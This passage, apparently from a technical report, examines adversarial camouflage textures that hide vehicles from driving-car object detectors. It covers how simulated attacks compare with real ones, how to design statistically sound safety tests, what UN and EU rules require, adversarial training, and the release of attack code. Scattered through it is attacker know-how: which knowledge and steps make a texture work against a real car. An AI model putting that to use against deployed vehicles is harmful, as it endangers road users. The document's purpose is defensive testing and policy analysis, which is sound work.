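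This evidence could mean that rendered results exaggerate the threat. The Peugeot's camouflage lost most of the effect it had in simulation. R-PGA worked less well on a model car than in CARLA and had little effect on larger detectors such as DINO and GLIP. Sign attacks that transferred well between research models mostly failed on commercial cars.

The other reading is that these tests used attacks no serious attacker would choose. The Peugeot carried a pattern made for another car and an old detector. Much of the optimisation of the stop-sign patterns was for distances that did not matter, and correcting this raised the violation rate from zero to about 70% without a new type of attack. Wang and colleagues left SysAdv out of their test on commercial cars because they selected only attacks that had been shown to transfer to unknown models, and SysAdv had not.

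Both readings are partly right, depending on what the attacker knows. An attacker can estimate a car's stopping distance from its speed, and SysAdv worked across several tracker settings. The detector's weights are much harder to obtain, and every attack here that reliably caused violations or collisions in a complete driving system was made with access to the model it had to fool. A score from a rendered test therefore probably greatly overstates the danger from an outsider who prints a published texture, but the failed tests are little evidence that a car is safe from someone who has the weights.

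The effect of vehicle textures on driving is also uncertain because most of the driving evidence concerns flat signs, cones and lidar shapes. If the detector's misses were independent, the 17% miss rate on the Peugeot would almost never produce six misses in a row, and the tracker would keep tracking the car. But a driver approaching a stationary car from behind in the same lane sees it from nearly the same angle throughout. The misses could therefore continue for the whole approach if the texture works from that angle, or there may be none if it doesn't. Di and colleagues' pooled photographs can't distinguish these cases, but running a tracker on film of a single approach to the camouflaged car could.

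## What simulated attacks can show in a safety test

A carmaker has its own detector's weights, so it can run the white-box version of these attacks before an outsider can. A successful attack shows that at least one texture, on one object in one set of conditions, makes the software fail in simulation. A failed attack shows only that this search found no such texture with the budget and views it used.

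How reassuring a failed search is depends on how often the search finds weaknesses that exist. Suppose a tester thinks there is an even chance that a detector is vulnerable, and the search finds the weakness in 60% of vulnerable detectors. After a failed search, the chance that the detector is vulnerable falls to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.4}{0.5\times0.4+0.5\times1}\approx 29\%$$

A second, independent search that also failed would lower the probability that a working attack exists to 14%. Running the same search again with new random numbers would lower it much less, because a fault such as a misaligned renderer would spoil both runs. Testers rarely know how likely a search is to find an attack that exists (60% here), but they can estimate it roughly by running the search on detectors that other attacks have already fooled. If the search can't fool those, its failure on the new detector is very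 weak evidence that the detector is robust.

### What a tester must know about the simulator

Before carrying a result over to a road vehicle, the tester needs to know how well the simulator reproduces an object with a strange pattern on it. Accuracy on ordinary cars is not enough, as these invented mAP@50 scores show:

| | Plain paint | Adversarial texture | Loss caused by the texture |
|---|---|---|---|
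| Simulator | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Photographs of the same scene | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

The simulator is off by 0.02 on plain paint, but by 0.47 on the loss that the test is meant to measure. Part of such a gap probably arises because the optimiser keeps whatever works best in the simulator, including patterns that work only because the simulator renders something incorrectly. The simulator's error will therefore tend to be larger on an optimised texture than on a random one, and to exaggerate the attack's effect.

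A tester can measure this by printing a few random patterns and a few optimised ones, photographing them on a real car, and rendering the same car from the same camera positions in similar light. The comparison should use the production camera's exposure, noise and compression, and the version of the perception software that runs in the vehicle.

The simulated system also has to include the parts of the real one that could correct the camera model's mistakes, such as the lidar and the tracker. If the test leaves them out, a successful attack shows that the camera model is vulnerable, but not whether the whole car is.

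An attack that fails in simulation may still work on a real car. In Unreal Engine, reflections from the car's metallic paint hid much of the FCA pattern, but an attacker could avoid those reflections by using matt film.

### A sound test in order

1. **Define the attacker.** Before the first run, the tester writes down which surface the attacker can cover, which colours they can print and whether they have the weights. Besides the white-box run, estimating the danger from an outsider takes a separate run with textures optimised on public detectors.
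2. **Choose objects and conditions.** These should come from the conditions in which the vehicle is supposed to drive, which engineers call its operational design domain. Each type of object needs several 3D models.
3. **Record benign detection.** The tester scores plain paint in every condition, with true boxes from the simulator's geometry instead of the detector's own output. If the detector misses a plain bus in fog, that is a safety problem in itself, so the tester reports the case even though no attack could make it worse.
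4. **Include random textures.** One noise pattern might be unusually harmful or harmless. Several are better, and some should have blocks of colour as large as those in the adversarial texture.
5. **Optimise under one set of conditions and score under another.** The tester holds back whole towns, kinds of weather and camera paths. Holding back random frames doesn't work, because the frame before and the frame after would be almost the same picture.
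6. **Move the camera.** It should approach and pass the object at realistic speeds, and the tester should record the longest run of consecutive misses as well as the average.
7. **Repeat on current detectors.** Each detector gets a new texture made against it, plus the textures made against the others.
8. **Run the whole system in closed loop.** Plain and random surfaces belong here too, because some driving models crash without an attack.

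Steps 3 and 4 allow a paired comparison. Suppose a tester drives past an adversarial bus and a randomly coloured one in the same 100 configurations. The detector fails on both buses in 15 configurations, on only the adversarial bus in 12, and on only the random one in two. The 15 shared failures do not show whether the optimisation had an effect. If it had none, each of the other 14 failures would be equally likely to involve either bus, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time. That is fairly good evidence that the optimisation matters, but the adversarial texture causes only ten more failures per 100 configurations than random paint.

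### How many configurations bound a failure rate

Suppose the tester fixes one texture, draws $n$ configurations at random and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were $p$, the probability of that outcome would be $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, the tester needs

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

For a limit of 1%, the test needs 299 configurations with no failures, and each failure raises that number. These numbers hold only if the tester sets the sample size in advance, rather than continuing until the result looks good.

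| Upper limit on the failure rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

Even if every attack in ALLUDE's 100 sampled configurations had failed, a random sample of that size would only have shown that attacks succeed in fewer than about 3% of configurations.

These numbers count configurations, and counting frames instead would greatly exaggerate the evidence. If each of $n$ configurations has $m$ frames, and results within a configuration have correlation $\rho$, the frames are worth roughly

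$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 300 configurations of 40 frames and a correlation of 0.5, the 12,000 frames are worth about 585. With a correlation of 1, which is close to what a parked car and a fixed camera produce, they are worth 300.

### Random sampling and worst-case search

Suppose the texture defeats the detector in five of 5,400 configurations. A tester who draws 299 at random has only a 25% chance of hitting any of the five. A result with no failures would still support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. That claim would be true, but an attacker who can choose the configuration needs only one of the five.

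Worst-case search looks for configurations that make the detector fail, for example by trying variations of whichever one lowered its confidence most. It may find failures quickly, but it can't estimate how common they are. If 50 of 300 searched runs fail, that doesn't mean 17% of all configurations would fail, because the search concentrated on variations of those that had already lowered the detector's confidence. The collision percentages from Boloor and colleagues' search for black lines on a road have the same limitation.

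A painted bus calls for some of each. The attacker chooses the paint and perhaps the parking place, but can't choose the weather or the speed of the next car. So the tester should search over textures, fix the strongest one, and then sample the conditions at random:

$$\text{search for }x^{*}=\arg\max_x\ P_{t\sim T}(\text{failure}\mid x),\quad\text{then estimate }P_{t\sim T}(\text{failure}\mid x^{*})\text{ on new conditions}$$

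The bound applies only to that texture and that distribution $T$. If $T$ gives every kind of weather equal weight, the estimate is not the failure rate on real roads, where heavy fog is much rarer than a clear noon. A better search could also find a texture that causes more failures, so a failed search does not prove that the detector is safe, however many random configurations are tested.

### UN rules on automated driving

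Regulators already accept simulation as evidence, with conditions. The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted a regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), but it has not yet taken legal effect. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, and the draft will count as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object. It covers cars, buses, lorries and two classes of light vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules.

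UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes several of the detailed requirements. Assessors must check that virtual, track and real-world tests together cover enough to support the manufacturer's safety case. The manufacturer must explain how it selected scenarios, which measure of coverage it used and what target it set. Foretellix sells software for this work, so its buying advice deserves some scepticism, but the quoted wording is useful.

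None of those paragraphs mentions an adversarial object. They refer to "reasonably foreseeable" situations, and assessors would have to judge whether an adversarial paint job is one of them.

A parallel set of rules, called a global technical regulation, is meant for countries such as the United States. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft as built around a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a vehicle is safe enough to sell, with no single performance score to pass. A June 2026 proposal would add a duty to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). That duty would be useful for adversarial tests, because a manufacturer would have to disclose if it had validated its simulator only on ordinary vehicles. The rules would not automatically bind US carmakers. NHTSA's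 *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country decides how much to bring into its own law.

At a May workshop on virtual testing for vehicle approval in general, participants still had to agree on credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026). Guidance on the new UN rules, including how to judge a simulation's credibility, was still being revised in September.

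### What EU law requires of a virtual test

EU law has detailed rules on simulation for fully automated vehicles. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the credibility of a virtual toolchain depends on its capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. The credibility assessment determines the uses for which the toolchain can support approval.

Several of the duties bear directly on rendered attacks:

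- The manufacturer must justify the tolerance it allows between simulated and real results for the purpose of the test. The rule sets no number. An error of 0.02 on plain cars might be acceptable for an ordinary braking test and useless for judging a texture.
- It must store every toolchain version that it used to produce certification data, and record the software and hardware. Such a record would help a tester trace a fault like ALLUDE's overly dark images on Linux.
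- It must measure the variance of any random model and be able to replay a run exactly. Simulated rain, with drops that change from frame to frame, is one example.
- It must check the code and calculations, partly to give assurance that the simulation won't behave unrealistically on inputs that nobody can test. An optimised texture is a hard case, because the optimiser may end up at just such an input.

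The Commission defines operational safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from, among other things, missed or false detections. If an advertisement on a bus happened to hide the bus from a detector, that would clearly be a safety failure. Someone who paints such a pattern on purpose exploits the same weakness, so a strict assessor could count that as a safety failure too. But neither the definition nor the five properties mention an attacker, and the manufacturer could argue that sabotage belongs under security.

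The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for automated valet parking in March 2026. Testers place the smallest road user the system can detect in the car's path, for example behind a curve or on a ramp. They vary its position and movement, but not its surface pattern. Approval authorities can request additional scenarios within the system's operating conditions, which may be the simplest way to test a patterned object without new legislation.

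### Safety standards and the AI Act

The main safety standards largely leave deliberate attacks to other standards. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but performs inadequately, such as when a camera misses a pedestrian in low sun. It excludes cybersecurity threats. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, a related standard for testing automated driving in motorway scenarios, also excludes cybersecurity, as well as misuse. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends vehicle safety work to AI components and covers the risk from their insufficient outputs, which would include missed detections whatever the cause.

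Dividing work between safety and security teams can leave adversarial textures unexamined. A safety engineer can call such a texture an attack and leave it to the security team. The security team may be looking for intruders in the car's software and networks, but an attacker can paint a texture on a bus without accessing either.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. However, Article 2 exempts products under EU vehicle-approval law from most of the Act's duties, including Article 15. Article 109 requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain vehicle rules. The Commission adopted both the 2022 regulation and its 2026 amendment under the provision that Article 109 changes, but the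 amendment's recitals don't mention the AI Act. So the clearest legal wording on adversarial inputs applies to cars only if the Commission writes it into a later vehicle rule.

The UN discussion may move away from AI test procedures for particular products. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an October 2026 paper from the Netherlands proposes regulating vehicle AI through the manufacturer's management processes instead. An auditor could then ask whether a company tests for adversarial objects, but there would be no standard test object, such as a painted bus, that every system had to detect.

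### Training a detector on adversarial textures

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the detector learns from attacked images as well as ordinary ones. For textures, the training problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x\in B_\epsilon(x_0)}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(R(x,t)),\,b_t\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the detector's weights, $b_t$ for the true boxes and $\ell$ for the detector's training error. The inner search finds a texture that makes this error large, and the outer step changes the weights to reduce it. As the detector improves, old textures stop working and the search has to start again.

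Generating new adversarial textures for training takes a lot of computation. If one texture takes ten updates with 40 views each, the program renders 400 images to produce it, and 1,000 textures need 400,000 images. Reusing a fixed collection takes much less computation, but the detector may just learn to recognise the patterns in that collection.

The best-known figures on the cost in ordinary accuracy come from pixel attacks on small photographs in ten classes. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the 2017 paper that made PGD the benchmark, adversarial training had this effect on the accuracy of the larger classifier:

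| Training | Ordinary images | Under a PGD attack with a budget of 8 out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The defence cost 7.9 points on ordinary images and gained 42.3 under attack. If every error did equal harm, it would pay off only when attacks made up more than about 16% of all images:

$$\frac{7.9}{7.9+42.3}\approx0.16$$

Painted buses will never be that common. A carmaker could still accept some loss if attacks caused much worse errors than ordinary mistakes, but eight points would be a very large loss for a vehicle that meets thousands of ordinary cars a day. These are old results on a different task, and the loss for a modern detector trained on textures could be much smaller or larger.

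Rendered scenes provide less evidence about defences. Liu and colleagues trained a small classifier on adversarial lighting, which helped it recognise photographed oranges, but the training changed the lighting and not the texture. The two defences that Hull and colleagues tried on tampered splatting scenes recovered few of the lost detections. Phute and colleagues say that others could add defences to UNDREAM, but their own experiments with it test only attacks.

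A fair test of any defence would make new textures against the defended detector, using its weights and any filter in front of it. Testing only with textures made for the undefended model could overstate the defence's strength, just as ordinary gradient attacks overstated the strength of defences that Athalye and colleagues later broke. The tester should also report the detector's scores on plain paint before and after adding the defence, separately for each weather and lighting condition, since an average could hide a loss that occurs mostly at night.

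### Reconstructed and generated scenes in industry

Driving companies are moving beyond hand-built towns like CARLA's. In March 2025 the British company Wayve presented GAIA-2, a neural network that generates video for several cameras at once from instructions about the car's movement, other road users and the weather. In February 2026 Waymo announced a world model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates lidar data as well as camera images. Both companies say their models can be used to rehearse rare and dangerous situations, which is also the argument for simulated attacks.

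Video generators are particularly weak tools for testing adversarial textures. A game engine stores the car's paint in a texture and draws the same paint in every frame. A video generator may have no UV map to fix the pattern to the car's surface, so a stripe could drift along the door between frames. Because it was trained on ordinary traffic, it might also alter a strange pattern so that the car looks more normal. The detector would then find the car, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the attack had failed. Gaussian splatting reconstructions keep a pattern fixed to the surface, but they usually also retain the lighting from the original photographs.

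Before using a generated scene in a safety test, a company could film a real car with a printed pattern, generate the same drive, and compare the pattern's position and the detector's confidence between the two, frame by frame. It would need to repeat the check whenever it retrained the generator.

Validation in industry also covers more than images. *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes how engineers validated CSPAS, a simulator used at Volvo Cars to develop and verify safety requirements. The paper mentions an earlier set-up whose validation left out the vehicle's sideways motion because of limits on the steering. Such gaps are normal and do little harm if people use the simulator only within the range that engineers checked. A simulator that predicts braking distances accurately could still render a painted door badly.

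### What open release gives attackers and defenders

Phute and colleagues have released the code for both their systems, along with their converted CARLA towns and objects. The UNDREAM repository includes attacks on DETR, YOLOv8 and YOLOv11. Anyone with a suitable computer can therefore optimise a texture without building the link between Unreal Engine and Mitsuba.

To make a simulated attack work against a real car, an attacker still needs the target model's weights or a texture that transfers from another model, a way to print the texture at full size, and an effect that lasts long enough to get past the tracker. Open-source attack code removes an engineering obstacle but provides none of these. A carmaker already has the weights, the cameras and the vehicles, so the same code brings it much closer to a useful result.

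Open materials have also helped researchers find weak claims. Phute and colleagues could test CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA against random noise only because the textures were available, and CAMOU did no better than noise on average. By contrast, Hull and colleagues had to test two defences without the original code, so the test may not have been fair.

The argument has limits. Some driving software is open source, so attackers can get its weights as easily as its developers can, and other weights can leak. Defenders have to fix every vehicle against an attacker who needs only one working pattern. After an attack is published, a carmaker may need months to retrain its detector, test it and update its cars, and during that time the method is useful mainly to attackers.

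It therefore makes sense to treat the parts of a release differently. Scenes, scoring code and random controls carry almost no risk, and other researchers need them to check results. Attack code for public detectors adds some risk, but the benefit of letting manufacturers test their own systems probably outweighs it. If a print-ready texture works on a car now in use, the manufacturer needs the file immediately, but other researchers can wait for it. Whoever finds such a texture should therefore report it privately and publish the method and scores after the fix.
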